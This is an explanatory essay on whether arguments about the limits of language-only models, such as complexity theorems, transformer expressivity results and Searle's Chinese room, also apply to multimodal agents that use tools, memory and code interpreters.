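# Do the limits of language-only models apply to multimodal agents that use tools?

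## Language models, multimodal models and agents that use tools

A language model is a program that continues a text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing to estimate which piece of text should come next. A chatbot is a language model whose text is a conversation. A *language-only model* takes in and produces only text, and has no tools or outside memory. A *multimodal model* also takes in images, sound or video. An *agent* is a model that can use tools, for example to run code, search the web or operate a computer, and that works in a loop in which it chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again. Many systems in use in 2026 are agents.

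Most of the well-known arguments about the limits of language models concern language-only models. To judge whether these arguments also apply to agents, we need to know what each part of an agent does.

### Tokens, forward passes and chain of thought

A language model processes text as *tokens*, pieces of text that each have a number in a fixed list. A common English word is usually one token, while a rare word or a long number is split into several. The network that processes them is nearly always a *transformer*, a design from 2017. Each of its layers combines the information at every position in the text with information from earlier positions, then transforms the result. After the last layer, the network outputs a probability for every token in the list, and the surrounding software picks one. Each run of the network is called a *forward pass* and yields one token, which the software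 appends to the text before running the network again.

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so a forward pass over a given text takes the same number of steps whether the next token finishes a nursery rhyme or gives the middle digits of a long product. Theorems about the limits of transformers start from this fact. A result from the last layer can return to the first only as a written token, so a model that writes more before it answers can do more computation in sequence.

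A model's *chain of thought* is the text it writes as intermediate steps before its answer. *Augmented Language Models* (Mialon, Dessì and colleagues, 2023), a survey of early attempts to extend language models, mentions a model that can give a celebrity's dates of birth and death but still get the age at death wrong. Once the model has written both dates, it only has to subtract. The survey doesn't settle whether a model that writes such steps is really reasoning or only producing a context that makes the right answer more likely. Its working definition avoids the question by treating reasoning as giving the model more computation steps before it answers.

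Wei and colleagues introduced the technique in 2022 by putting a few worked examples in the prompt, which the model then imitated. Kojima and colleagues found that the bare instruction to think step by step also did well, though less well than the examples. Mialon and colleagues collected early scores on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems in arithmetic (percentage correct):

| Model | Answer only | With chain of thought | With chain of thought and a calculator |
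|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-davinci-002 | 15.6 | 46.9 | 46.9 |
| OpenAI code-davinci-002 | 19.7 | 63.1 | 65.4 |
| Google PaLM 540B | 17.0 | 54.0 | 58.0 |

Writing out the steps roughly tripled the scores, and using a calculator as well added another zero to four points. The calculator probably helped so little because the sums in these problems are small, so most of the remaining errors came from choosing which numbers to add.

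All this writing counts toward a *token budget*, the most text a model may read and write on one task. Part of this limit is technical. OpenAI's reference page *GPT-6 Astra* lists a context window of 1,050,000 tokens for that model, with at most 922,000 for input and 128,000 for output. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a context window of a million tokens and a maximum output of 128,000 for the current Claude models, compared with 200,000 and 32,000 for the older Claude Opus 4.1. Whoever runs the model can set a lower limit, often to save money. At OpenAI's standard price of $50 per million output tokens, a 128,000-token answer costs $6.40, not counting the input.

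### How an image reaches a model

An image can take two routes. On the first, an *image encoder*, a network that developers train together with the model, cuts the picture into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers of the kind that represents a text token inside the transformer. The transformer then handles patches and words in one sequence. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described this in an explainer of early 2024 as translating pixels into tokens, after which the data can go into the same underlying architecture as text. Because the two parts learn together, a wrong answer about a picture during training leads to corrections in the encoder as well, and the encoder gets better at passing on the details that questions turn on. (Some developers train the encoder on its own first and connect it later, with further training to fit the two together.)

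On the second route, a separate program writes a caption for the picture, and the model reads the caption. Suppose a photograph shows four mugs on a shelf, the third with a chipped rim, and the captioning program writes "four mugs on a wooden shelf". If a user asks which mug is damaged, the model can't tell, because the caption doesn't mention the chip. An encoder can also lose the chip if the resolution is too low, but it doesn't require anyone to choose in advance which details to put into words. Letting the model send follow-up questions to the captioning program helps somewhat, although the replies are still text. By the definitions above, a model behind a captioning program is a language-only model with a tool attached, even if the product as a whole accepts photographs.

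### The agent loop

A *tool* is a program outside the model, such as a code interpreter or a search engine, that the model can call and whose output it receives. A language model outputs only tokens, so a *tool call* is text in an agreed format that names the tool and gives its input. The software that acts on this text is the *harness*, which some writers call a scaffold. It also supplies the model with prompts, tools and memory, and runs the loop. One round of the loop goes as follows.

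1. The harness sends the model the task, the record of what has happened so far and a description of each available tool.
2. The model writes, one forward pass per token. It may begin with some chain of thought and then write a tool call.
3. The harness recognises the call and runs the tool with the input that the model wrote.
4. The harness adds the tool's output to the model's context.
5. The model continues from the longer text, either with another call or with its final answer. If the steps or tokens run out first, the harness stops the loop.

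OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, states that in the third step the developer's application runs the tool and returns the result with the call's identifier. The same is true in a newer mode where the model continues reasoning or calls other tools while the first one is still running.

What a tool call can do depends on what the harness connects it to. Mialon and colleagues saw no apparent difference, for the model, between writing Python code that solves a sum and writing Python code that moves a robotic arm. The harness also determines how much of a long tool output the model receives and what happens after an error, so the choice of harness affects test results.

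### One multiplication, by hand and by tool

Take 738,204,915,627 × 460,193,857,082. The product is 339,717,367,439,281,506,420,414.

A model that must answer without intermediate steps has to write this number from left to right, producing each token in a single forward pass. The middle digits are the hardest. The twelfth digit from the right depends on twelve products of two digits, plus the carry from the eleven columns to its right, none of which the model has written down.

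With chain of thought, the model can work through the multiplication as a pupil would on paper. It multiplies the first number by 2, the last digit of the second number, and writes 1,476,409,831,254. It then multiplies by the next digit, 8, shifts the result one place and writes 59,056,393,250,160. The two rows add up to 60,532,803,081,414. Two of the twelve digits are zeros, so eight more rows follow, each with its own carries and its own addition to the running total. The ten rows alone contain 184 digits, including the zeros that shift them into place. Each step is small, but the model performs all of them itself by predicting tokens, and one unnoticed wrong carry will make the answer wrong.

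With a code interpreter, the model writes a tool call that contains the line `print(738204915627 * 460193857082)`. The harness runs the line in Python, which multiplies whole numbers of this length exactly. The harness then adds the 24-digit output to the context, and the model copies it into its reply.

Python did all the arithmetic here, and the harness only passed text back and forth. The model had to recognize that the question called for multiplication, choose the tool over working out the product itself, and copy 24 digits into the tool and 24 digits out of it. The model does less than before, but it can still make mistakes. If it drops a digit when copying the numbers in, Python will return the correct product of the wrong numbers.

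### From prompted tools to trained ones

Many early systems of this kind relied on the prompt alone for tool use. ReAct (Yao et al., 2022) used a few examples in the prompt to show the model how to mix reasoning steps with three actions: search Wikipedia, look something up in it, and finish with an answer. PAL, from the same year, had the model write its solution as a program for an interpreter to run. PAL reached 72.0% on GSM8K, above every calculator score in the table.

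CSET listed several more ambitious combinations in early 2024: ChatGPT plugins that could add items to a grocery order or send a calculation to Wolfram Alpha; Google's PaLM-E, which turned plain English into commands for robots; and AutoGPT, an early harness that let a model browse the web. Models that accept images alongside text had been in wide use only since May 2023. Most agents of that time were too unreliable for real use. PaLM-E could plan and carry out four steps to pick up an object, but no model could reliably work out the clicks and keystrokes needed to buy the cheapest flight between two cities.

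Mialon and colleagues had already described drawbacks of prompting. Someone must find a prompt that works and write examples for each new task, long prompts take a lot of computation to process, and only a limited number of examples fit into the context. Training avoids much of this. In the simplest form, developers train the model to imitate written records that include tool calls.

Reinforcement learning trains a model to use tools without anyone writing out the right sequence of calls in advance. The model attempts a task many times inside the loop, with working tools, and a grader scores each attempt, for instance by checking whether the code passes its tests. Training then adjusts the network to make the choices behind high-scoring attempts more likely, including when to call a tool and what to send it.

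In its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI names reinforcement learning as one of the main investments behind the model. In the system card, the safety report that accompanies a release, OpenAI attributes improved alignment partly to its grading during reinforcement learning. According to the developer guide, OpenAI trained Astra to divide work and delegate it to subagents that run in parallel. Mialon and colleagues had already classed calls to another model as tool use in 2023, when a person still had to set up most of these calls by hand.

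### "Language-only" as a test condition

Image input and tool use are now standard. According to Anthropic, all its current models support both. GPT-6 Astra takes text and images, and OpenAI lists web search, a code interpreter, computer control and image generation among its tools. Astra itself outputs only text, so any picture a user gets from it comes from a separate program that Astra has called. Small models also support image input and tool use. According to Meta's announcement, quoted in ETV Bharat's *From Wearable Agent To Heavy Coding* (2026), the company's smallest model, Muse Ember, natively understands text, images, audio and video and can call tools in sequence.

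Developers' safety tests have changed accordingly. For example, the contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a system card update, includes entries called "Vision" and "Broken Search Tool".

Multimodal models that use tools are still often called language models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes it as a "large language model" and in the next sentence reports gains in computer use. Readers who take the label literally will wrongly assume that the model works only with language.

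A researcher who wants to study a language-only model today can send one of these systems a prompt with no images and no list of tools. Chain of thought is harder to remove. OpenAI does not let developers set the reasoning effort of GPT-6 Astra to "none", though it does for the smaller GPT-6 Luna, and Anthropic lists the corresponding feature as always on for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. Researchers therefore cannot reproduce the "answer only" condition of the GSM8K table on these larger models by changing a setting. Withholding tools also does not undo the model's training, so the researcher is measuring a model without something its developers trained it to rely on.

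Theorists and experimenters have argued that a language model working in text alone cannot compute, plan, verify or understand certain things. Do those limits still apply when the model can also take in images, run code, search, store notes and act in a loop?

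## The inference from model to system, premise by premise

Anyone who carries a limit over from a language-only model to an agent relies, usually without spelling it out, on an argument of this shape:

1. A language-only model cannot do tasks of class T.
2. In the agent, such a model is the only part that reasons.
3. A system cannot do reasoning that its only reasoning part cannot do.
4. So the agent cannot do T.

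T could be multiplying long numbers, planning deliveries or understanding a story. *Liquid Interfaces* (2026), a paper on how autonomous systems could work together, makes a recent version of the inference. It lists five limits of language models, taken from theoretical work by Mohsin and colleagues, and concludes that agentic systems are not guaranteed to always be correct, "even when augmented with planning or retrieval mechanisms". Two of the five, fragile retrieval and poor alignment between text and other kinds of input, already concern models with something added. The other three (unavoidable hallucination, loss of information over long inputs, brittle reasoning) are limits of the model itself, and extending them to agents requires something like premises 2 and 3.

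The conclusion follows from the premises if T consists of reasoning tasks and "cannot" and "reasons" keep the same meaning throughout. Most of the argument's problems involve these conditions.

### Premise 1: the model cannot do T

Theorems, test results and thought experiments all support premise 1, but they support different claims, because "cannot" has at least four meanings here.

A model may be unable to do a task *in one forward pass*. Some problems need more sequential steps than the network's layers can perform, and limits of this kind can be proved. A theorem by Varin and Vishal Sikka, for example, depends on how much computation a transformer does per token. A language-only model can sometimes overcome such a limit by using chain of thought, without tools.

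A model may be unable to do a task *within a token budget*. Multiplying two 1,000-digit numbers by the school method takes about a thousand rows of about a thousand digits each. Even at three digits per token, that is more than 300,000 tokens, and the largest current models can output at most 128,000. A bigger budget or a shorter method would remove this limit.

A model may be unable to do a task *reliably after present training*. In *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans (2023) reported that he could not get his language model to follow if-then-else instructions reliably, although it followed plain if-then instructions after he reworked the wording. He presumed that better models would have less trouble. This kind of limit is measured on particular models, and the next release may not have it.

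Finally, a model may be unable to do a task *in principle, for lack of meaning*. On this view, a model trained only on text has no connection to the things words stand for, and more text cannot supply one. Bender and Koller make this kind of argument with their thought experiment about an octopus that taps a telegraph cable.

Premise 1 is probably true for some T on each of the first three meanings, and philosophers dispute whether it is true on the fourth. But people often use evidence for one meaning to support a claim about another. For example, a theorem about a single forward pass doesn't settle what a model can do with 100,000 tokens of reasoning, and a poor score in 2023 doesn't establish an inability in principle.

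### Premise 2: nothing else in the agent reasons

The case for premise 2 starts from the division of labour in a tool call. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) stresses that the model's part is only to produce text, and *AI Agents vs. Agentic AI* (2025) describes language models as the core reasoning components of agents. In the long multiplication above, Python received one line of code and nothing about the user's question, so only the model did any reasoning, if reasoning means working out what to do next.

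*A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) counts both a compiler and a second language model that acts as judge or verifier as part of the environment, not the agent, because the agent cannot alter them. The second model reasons if the first one does, so this boundary between agent and environment does not separate parts that reason from parts that don't.

An interpreter or a planner also does much of what people ordinarily call reasoning. A classical planner takes a description of the starting situation, the goal and the available actions, and searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal. We would say a person who did this on paper was reasoning.

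Computer scientists have attributed part of a system's computation to software far simpler than a Python interpreter. When Schuurmans connected a language model to an outside memory, he limited the connecting software to regular expressions, which are patterns for finding pieces of text, so that nobody could attribute the result to outside processing. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, nevertheless judged that those patterns "offload computational responsibility from the language model", and a Python interpreter surely offloads much more.

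A defender of premise 2 can reply that all this is computation, and that reasoning requires understanding. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) held that his adding machine understood nothing. But he held the same of every computer that merely runs a program, so if reasoning requires what he called understanding, the language model doesn't reason either, and premise 2 is false of every agent. If reasoning means computing the steps, premise 2 is still false of an agent with a planner.

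It is more plausible on an intermediate reading, where "reasoning" means interpreting an open-ended request and deciding what to do about it. But premise 1 must then also be about interpreting and deciding, so a proof that a model cannot multiply long numbers in one pass does not support it.

The words "such a model" also need checking, because the model inside a current agent is usually multimodal and trained to use tools. A theorem about transformers still applies to it if it has the architecture the theorem assumes. A test score from a model that never had images or tools may not apply, and an argument that assumes a model trained only on text needs a further step before it applies to this one.

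### Premise 3: the whole can reason no better than the part

A system can work out things that its only reasoning part couldn't work out alone, although Premise 3, which implies otherwise, sounds like a truism. For example, many people who could never multiply two twelve-digit numbers in their heads can do it with pencil and paper. The person still does all the reasoning, and the paper only keeps the carries and the rows.

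The mistake is a form of the *fallacy of composition*, which is to assume that a whole has a property because its parts do, without checking whether that kind of property carries over. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives the example of excellent investigators, who may make a poor team if they cannot work together. Some properties do carry over. If every part of a thing is visible, so is the thing. Fallacy Files, an online catalogue of fallacies, calls such properties *expansive*, a word it borrows from Nelson Goodman. Invisibility is not expansive, since a table is visible but consists of atoms too small to see. Inability is not expansive either, since parts that cannot do a task alone may be able to do it together.

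Schuurmans's paper in effect proves the pencil-and-paper point. A language model that reads at most a fixed length of text, and always gives the same output for the same input, is equivalent to a *finite automaton*, a machine with a fixed number of states. Such a machine cannot, for instance, check whether brackets match in texts of unlimited length, because it would have to count without limit. Schuurmans gave one model, Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B, an outside memory that was essentially a table of names and values. He then had the two together imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer.

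A Turing machine reads one symbol at a time from an endless tape. Its current state and the symbol it reads determine what it writes, which way it moves along the tape and which state comes next. The machine that Schuurmans chose has 15 states and two symbols and is *universal*, meaning that with the right starting tape it can carry out any computation that any computer can. One cycle of the imitation went like this:

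1. The software fetched the prompt for the current state from memory and inserted the symbol at the current place on the tape.
2. The model replied with a short line of assignments that gave the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state.
3. The software stored these values in memory and started again.

One of the 15 states treats both symbols alike, so the model could receive only 29 different prompts. Schuurmans tried all 29 with the randomness in the model's output switched off, and got the right reply each time. With that setting, the same prompt always produces the same reply, so the 29 checks cover computations of any length.

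The model could not have done this alone, and the memory only stores what it receives. Premise 3 is therefore false as a general principle, even when the system's other parts do almost no reasoning. The result only shows what is possible in principle, since it requires unlimited memory, which no physical machine has, and one model call per tape symbol would be extremely slow. Schuurmans described the model's behaviour as brittle, and some other models he tried failed. The model could in principle run any algorithm this way, yet he couldn't trust it with if-then-else instructions, so the claim that a system "cannot" do something may be false about what is possible in principle but true about what it does reliably.

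Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini later claimed universality for a model without outside help. With a single system prompt, they got Google's gemini-1.5-pro-001 to correctly apply each of the 2,027 rules of a system that can simulate the same Turing machine. Their set-up adds each new output to the end of a string, while the model's context window moves along the string from the front. The string can grow far longer than the window, so something other than the model has to store it. Their description of the model as "unaided" is therefore debatable, and one could equally call the result another case of a model with an outside memory.

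A defender of premise 3 can narrow it to the claim that a system cannot do what its only reasoning part cannot do *even with the system's help*. That is much harder to deny. But premise 1 then has to be about the model with that help, and theorems and tests about language-only models don't establish this version of premise 1.

### When the inference is valid

A limit on the model also limits the agent if every way of completing the task requires the model to perform a step it cannot perform, and no tool can perform that step instead or make it easy enough for the model.

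*From Tokens To Agents* (2026) uses the example of a question about today's weather in Vienna. A model alone can only make up an answer or state that it has none. It lacks the data, which a call to a weather service supplies. Because the tool performs the step that the model could not, the inference from the model's limits to the system's fails.

Suppose an agent has a planner, and only the model can turn a user's request into the formal goal the planner needs. The user asks for a delivery schedule in which nothing arrives before noon. If the model always turns "not before noon" into "before noon", the planner will find a correct schedule for the wrong goal. If nothing else in the system checks the goal, the agent has the same limit as the model, however good the planner is.

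The condition is hard to meet because it covers "every route." In the delivery case, the harness could show the user the goal in plain words before the planner starts, and the user could correct it. An agent can often search for what it doesn't know, try something and read the error message, or pass the problem to a second model. Showing that an agent cannot do T requires ruling out all of these routes.

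For a task that the model hands to a tool, a simple chain of probabilities shows where the model's weaknesses still count:

P(success) = P(task stated correctly) × P(tool correct) × P(result read correctly)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives the tool the right input 90% of the time, the tool never errs, and the model reads and reports the output correctly 95% of the time. Then the system succeeds 85.5% of the time (0.90 × 1 × 0.95 = 0.855).

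The model's own success rate at the tool's job appears nowhere in this product. It could be zero. For the agent to be unable to do the task by this route, one of the three factors has to be zero, and a weakness of the model matters only insofar as it lowers the first or the last. (The chain begins once the model has decided to call the tool. When it skips the tool, it falls back on its own rate.)

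Multiplying the overall rates assumes that the errors are independent, so that stating a task correctly makes a correct reading neither more nor less likely. Real errors may cluster, for instance when a confusing task causes both kinds. With the numbers above, success would be 90% if every misreading fell on a task the model had already misstated, and 85% if none did, so the assumption hardly matters for a single call. It matters a great deal when ten calls in a row must all succeed. The chance of success would be 0.855 to the tenth power, or about 21%, if the calls failed independently, but 85.5% if failures always hit the same tasks.

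The chain also leaves out the agent's loop. If half of the wrong inputs produce an error message, and the model then gets one more try with the same 90% chance of getting the input right, the first factor rises from 0.90 to 0.945 and the product rises to about 0.90.

### The Chinese room

Philosophers argued about the step from part to whole long before anyone built agents on language models. In a 1980 paper, Searle responded to programs from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man gets a burnt hamburger and storms out of the restaurant without paying. When asked whether he ate the hamburger, people say no, although the story never mentions whether he did. Schank's programs could give answers of this sort, and some researchers concluded that the programs literally understood the stories.

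Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a book of rules in English. The rules tell him which Chinese symbols to hand out in response to others, going by their shapes alone. The people outside call the symbols they pass in "questions" and the symbols he hands out "answers", and the answers are as good as a native speaker's. Searle still understands no Chinese. He argued that a computer running these rules as a program has nothing he lacks, so running the program doesn't make it understand Chinese either.

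The *systems reply* to Searle holds that the man is one part of a system that also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols, and that the system as a whole understands even if the man does not. Replacing the man with a language model, and the book and paper with tools and memory, turns this reply into an objection to premise 3.

Searle answered that the man could memorize the rules and the symbols, do all the work in his head and leave the room. He would then contain the entire system and still not know what the Chinese word for hamburger means. Searle also argued that the reply begs the question, because its only evidence that the system understands is that it gives the right answers, and the dispute was over whether right answers are enough.

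The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* collects decades of responses. Jack Copeland argued that even if the man memorizes the rules, something inside his head might understand Chinese although he does not, just as parts of our brains solve equations for catching a ball that we could not solve ourselves. Paul and Patricia Churchland pointed out that a whole brain understands English although no single neuron does. John McCarthy, in his *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), compared the man to Mr. Hyde and the process he carries out to Dr. Jekyll. He thought that the process could understand Chinese, if certain other conditions were met, although the man did not.

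These critics seem right that the man's lack of understanding doesn't entail that the system lacks it too. But this doesn't show that the system understands, and Searle's complaint about begging the question still applies to anyone who infers understanding from good answers alone.

Supporters of the *robot reply* grant that a computer shut in a room cannot know what a hamburger is, and propose putting it in a robot with a camera and arms. Searle answered that this concedes that understanding is not just a matter of manipulating symbols. He added that he could repeat the experiment with himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he received would come from the camera, and some of those he handed out would move the arms, but he would not know this, and to him they would be just more symbols. Jerry Fodor objected that this shows only that a man passing symbols along is the wrong kind of link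 between a computer and the world, and that other links might be the right kind.

*Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) applies the same thought to language models, separating the "bare-bones" model, which only predicts sequences, from the system around it. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Murray Shanahan observed that a simple chatbot can't walk over to a pot, look inside and report whether it is full of water. He thought that using the word "belief" requires gradually less caution as systems gain such capabilities.

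Searle's own argument does not need premise 3. His claim covers every program, including a code interpreter or a planner. If he is right, the limit applies to an agent without any inference from part to whole. To reject that conclusion, one must either dispute his claim about programs or hold, with Fodor, that a suitable link to the world adds something no program contains. A performance test could not reveal this limit, because Searle stipulated that the room's answers were indistinguishable from a native speaker's. His argument therefore gives no reason to expect an agent to get a task wrong.

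### The reverse error

It is also a mistake to infer a model's ability from the success of the system that contains it. This is the *fallacy of division*. An excellent research team may have essential members who do its administration and no research. Similarly, when an agent uses Python to return the correct 24-digit product, the result is no evidence that its model can multiply.

Schuurmans wrote that large language models are already computationally universal, "provided only that they have access to an unbounded external memory". A reader can easily drop that condition and credit the model with something he proved only for the model and the memory together. When an agent succeeds with tools, it is often much less clear how much the model contributed. The success doesn't show whether the model could have succeeded alone, since a model may call a calculator for a sum it could have done itself.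 To find out, an evaluator has to rerun the test without the tool.

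## Limits from computational complexity

*Hallucination Stations* (Sikka and Sikka, 2025) gives a short proof, based on the fixed amount of computation in a forward pass, that language models must fail at tasks beyond a certain complexity. The theorem explicitly includes agents, so, taken literally, it implies that tools cannot help with those tasks.

Sikka and Sikka posted the six-page preprint in July 2025, and it drew little notice until Wired featured it months later. Landymore's article for the news site Futurism, *AI Agents Are Mathematically Incapable of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds*, repeated what Vishal Sikka had told Wired about agents: "There is no way they can be reliable." Futurium's undated post *Human Checkpoints for Review and Judgment in the Age of AGI* used the claim to argue that people should review the work of autonomous agents.

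### A bound on one forward pass

A transformer combines information from different positions in a text through attention, which compares the text's tokens with one another. For N tokens, each represented as a list of d numbers, this takes on the order of N² · d operations, whatever the text is about. Sikka and Sikka measured Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, and found that every 17-token prompt took exactly 109,243,372,873 operations, whether it was a request to explain renewable energy or a small algebra problem.

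According to their Theorem 1, if a prompt of N tokens contains a task of complexity O(n³) or higher, where n is smaller than N, a language model or an agent based on one "will unavoidably hallucinate in its response". (O(n³) means that the number of steps grows no faster than n³, apart from a constant factor.) They also count a right answer as a hallucination if the model reached it by accident.

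The proof relies on the time-hierarchy theorem, which Hartmanis and Stearns published in 1965. If one time limit grows sufficiently faster than another, some yes-or-no problems are solvable within the larger limit but not within the smaller one. One can construct such a problem by assigning an input to each program that runs within the smaller limit. A program with the larger limit then runs each of those programs on its assigned input and gives the opposite answer. Sikka and Sikka take N² · d as the smaller limit and conclude that there are infinitely many tasks that a language model cannot perform.

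This is roughly right for a model that must answer with a single token after a single forward pass. But N² · d is the computation for one token, and an answer can have many. Software normally keeps the intermediate results for earlier tokens, so the total attention work for a text of T tokens is about T² · d. A model that reads a 1,000-token prompt and writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning does about 10,000 times as much attention work as the bound for its prompt allows.

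Sikka and Sikka considered this objection in their discussion of reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. They doubted that it helps, because each step still has the same limited complexity and because token budgets are far too small for many tasks. The limit on each step doesn't limit the sum of the steps. The budget is a better reason, though it makes the limit one of length, which a tool may remove. (They also cited experiments on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a matter of long step-by-step execution.)

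The theorem also treats a rate of growth as if it were a fixed threshold. Multiplying two 2 × 2 matrices by the school method is an instance of a cubic task, and nobody thinks it is beyond a language model. The formula can also be far from the actual number of operations. The paper's own measurement is 109 billion operations for 17 tokens. If N² · d were the total, d would have to be 378 million, whereas real models use a few thousand. For short prompts, most of the computation is in operations whose number grows only in proportion to N, and the bound leaves these out.

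Another problem is that the argument requires a lower bound on the time a task needs, and the running time of one algorithm is only an upper bound. The school method for multiplying n × n matrices takes about n³ steps, but in 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes about n^2.81. Showing that a task is beyond the model requires a proof that *no* algorithm does it faster. The time-hierarchy theorem proves this for specially constructed problems, but it doesn't establish whether the same is true of matrix multiplication or airline scheduling.

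One of Sikka and Sikka's examples is the task of listing every string of k tokens from a set of n. They add that a model also cannot correctly say how many such strings there are. The list has nᵏ entries, so no computer can print it in fewer than nᵏ steps, but calculating the number nᵏ is much easier. With two tokens and strings of length 20, it is 2²⁰ = 1,048,576, which takes a few multiplications. The list would contain about 21 million tokens, too many for any current model to write, but an agent can produce it with a short program that saves the strings to a file.

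The extension to agents assumes that all of an agent's operations stay within the model's bound. This holds for an agent without tools, but Python doesn't run inside the forward pass, so an agent with a code interpreter isn't subject to the bound. Sikka and Sikka seem to accept this. Near the end of the paper, they mention composite systems as a way to mitigate the limits and write that several models working together "can obviously achieve higher abilities". According to Landymore, Vishal Sikka also told Wired that "you can build components around LLMs that overcome those limitations". The theorem's wording is therefore much stronger than the claim Sikka and Sikka defend.

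### Twenty cities

Sikka and Sikka's main example for agents is the travelling-salesperson problem, in which the task is to find the shortest round trip that visits each of n cities once, given the distances between them. If one agent claims to have found the shortest route, they argue, a second agent without precomputed bounds, heuristics or approximations can check the claim only by comparing the route with all (n − 1)!/2 possible tours. For 20 cities this is 19!/2, or about 6 × 10¹⁶ tours, which would take almost two years to compare at a billion tours a second.

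An exact method, the Held–Karp algorithm of 1962, needs none of those aids and still avoids most of the comparisons. It works like this:

1. Choose a home city.
2. For each other city, record its distance from home.
3. Take every set of two cities, then every set of three, and so on. For each set and each city in it, find the shortest path that starts at home, passes through the whole set and ends at that city.
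4. When the set contains all the other cities, add the distance back home and keep the smallest total.

Step 3 reduces the computation. If the set is Paris, Lyon and Turin and the path must end in Turin, the program compares only two paths, home–Paris–Lyon–Turin and home–Lyon–Paris–Turin, and discards the longer one. This eliminates the many tours that begin with the discarded path. For larger sets, the program reuses the best paths it has stored for smaller ones.

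The calculation takes about n² · 2ⁿ steps for n cities. For 20 cities, that is 400 × 1,048,576, or about 4 × 10⁸, which a compiled program can finish in seconds. An agent with a code interpreter can run this textbook algorithm and compare the shortest length with the length of the claimed route. It can therefore do the check that was supposed to be beyond it, provided the model writes the program correctly and copies the distances without error.

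A language-only model could not do the agent's calculation for 20 cities by chain of thought. Even at one token per step, the calculation would need more than 3,000 times the largest current output limit, which is 128,000 tokens.

### What a transformer can compute

Other theorists have proved more precise results about transformers, with explicit conditions. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) studies function composition, which means applying one lookup to the result of another. For example, a prompt might list the mothers of n people and the professions of n women, then ask for the profession of John's mother.

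They proved that a single transformer layer can't do this reliably if

H(d + 1)p < n log₂ n

Here H is the number of attention heads (units that work in parallel within the layer), d is the number of values each head outputs, and p is the number of bits per value.

The proof involves three imaginary people. Faye knows all the professions, Grace knows all the mothers, and Xavier has to answer the question. Faye and Grace can send messages to Xavier but not to each other. Faye can't tell which woman Xavier will need, so she has to send her whole list, which takes about n log₂ n bits.

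Faye, Grace and Xavier could send fewer bits by using a transformer layer. Each head computes a weighted average of values from all the tokens, so each person can add up the terms from their own part of the prompt. Faye then sends Xavier only her totals, which are d + 1 numbers of p bits for each of the H heads, or H(d + 1)p bits altogether. If this is less than n log₂ n, at least two different lists of professions must produce the same message, and Xavier can't tell which is the real one. A layer below this size therefore can't always answer correctly.

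With 12 heads, 64 values per head and 16 bits per value, Faye's message has 12,480 bits, and the theorem applies when there are about 1,220 people or more. With 2,000 people, the layer gets at least 14% of questions wrong, averaged over random lists. This guaranteed minimum never exceeds one third, however long the lists are.

Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not extend to models with several layers, and current models have dozens. *Limits of Deep Learning* (2024) extends the bound to state-space models, an alternative to the transformer, but again only for one layer. Peng and colleagues also thought that a short chain of thought could plausibly avoid the limit, since the model can first write down who John's mother is. For long chains of lookups, they proved that the number of written steps must grow at least in proportion to √(n/Hdp). With the values above and a list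 of a million entries, this square root is only about nine, and the theorem does not specify the constant factor, so the bound is weak in practice.

Other researchers had proposed connecting transformers to knowledge graphs, which are databases that store facts as links between things. Peng and colleagues called these graphs "precisely the right tool for performing function composition".

Another of their theorems holds for any number of layers. Computing a forward pass over N tokens needs working memory that grows only with the logarithm of N, about enough to store a few positions in the text. The problems solvable with this little memory form a class called L. Most computer scientists believe that L excludes some quite simple problems, such as whether a chain of permitted steps leads from a given start to a given goal. If so, no transformer can solve such a problem at every size in one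 forward pass. The belief about L is unproven, however, and nobody knows at what problem size transformers would start to fail. Peng and colleagues described complexity results of this kind as "mere warnings".

The picture changes when the model may write before it answers. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much difference the number of written tokens makes for an input of length n:

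| Tokens written before the answer | Problems that transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| None | At most those in TC⁰, a small class that circuits of fixed depth can solve |
| About log n | At most those in L |
| About n | All that a finite automaton can solve, and perhaps some more |
| A polynomial in n, such as n² or n³ | Exactly those in P, the class that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

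A transformer can imitate a Turing machine by recording each of the machine's steps as a token. The transformer has no tape, so to find the symbol at the machine's current position, it must look back through its own text for what the machine last wrote there. Merrill and Sabharwal designed an attention mechanism that does this. With it, a transformer can do in t tokens whatever a Turing machine does in t steps.

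Every task that a computer can do in cubic time is in P, so a suitable transformer can do it too. This contradicts Sikka and Sikka's theorem as they worded it, but their point about budgets still matters, because a limit on output restricts the size of the task. If a task of size n takes n³ tokens, the largest that fits into an output of 128,000 tokens is size 50, which takes 125,000, since size 51 would take 132,651.

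The proof uses an idealised form of attention, small changes to the standard architecture, and numbers whose precision grows slowly with the length of the text. The upper limits in the table don't depend on the architectural changes. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. Merrill and Sabharwal thought that a polynomial number of forward passes through a large model would probably be intractable in practice. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) cites a related result by Li and colleagues, who showed that chain of thought lets transformers with a fixed number of layers and finite precision solve inherently serial problems.

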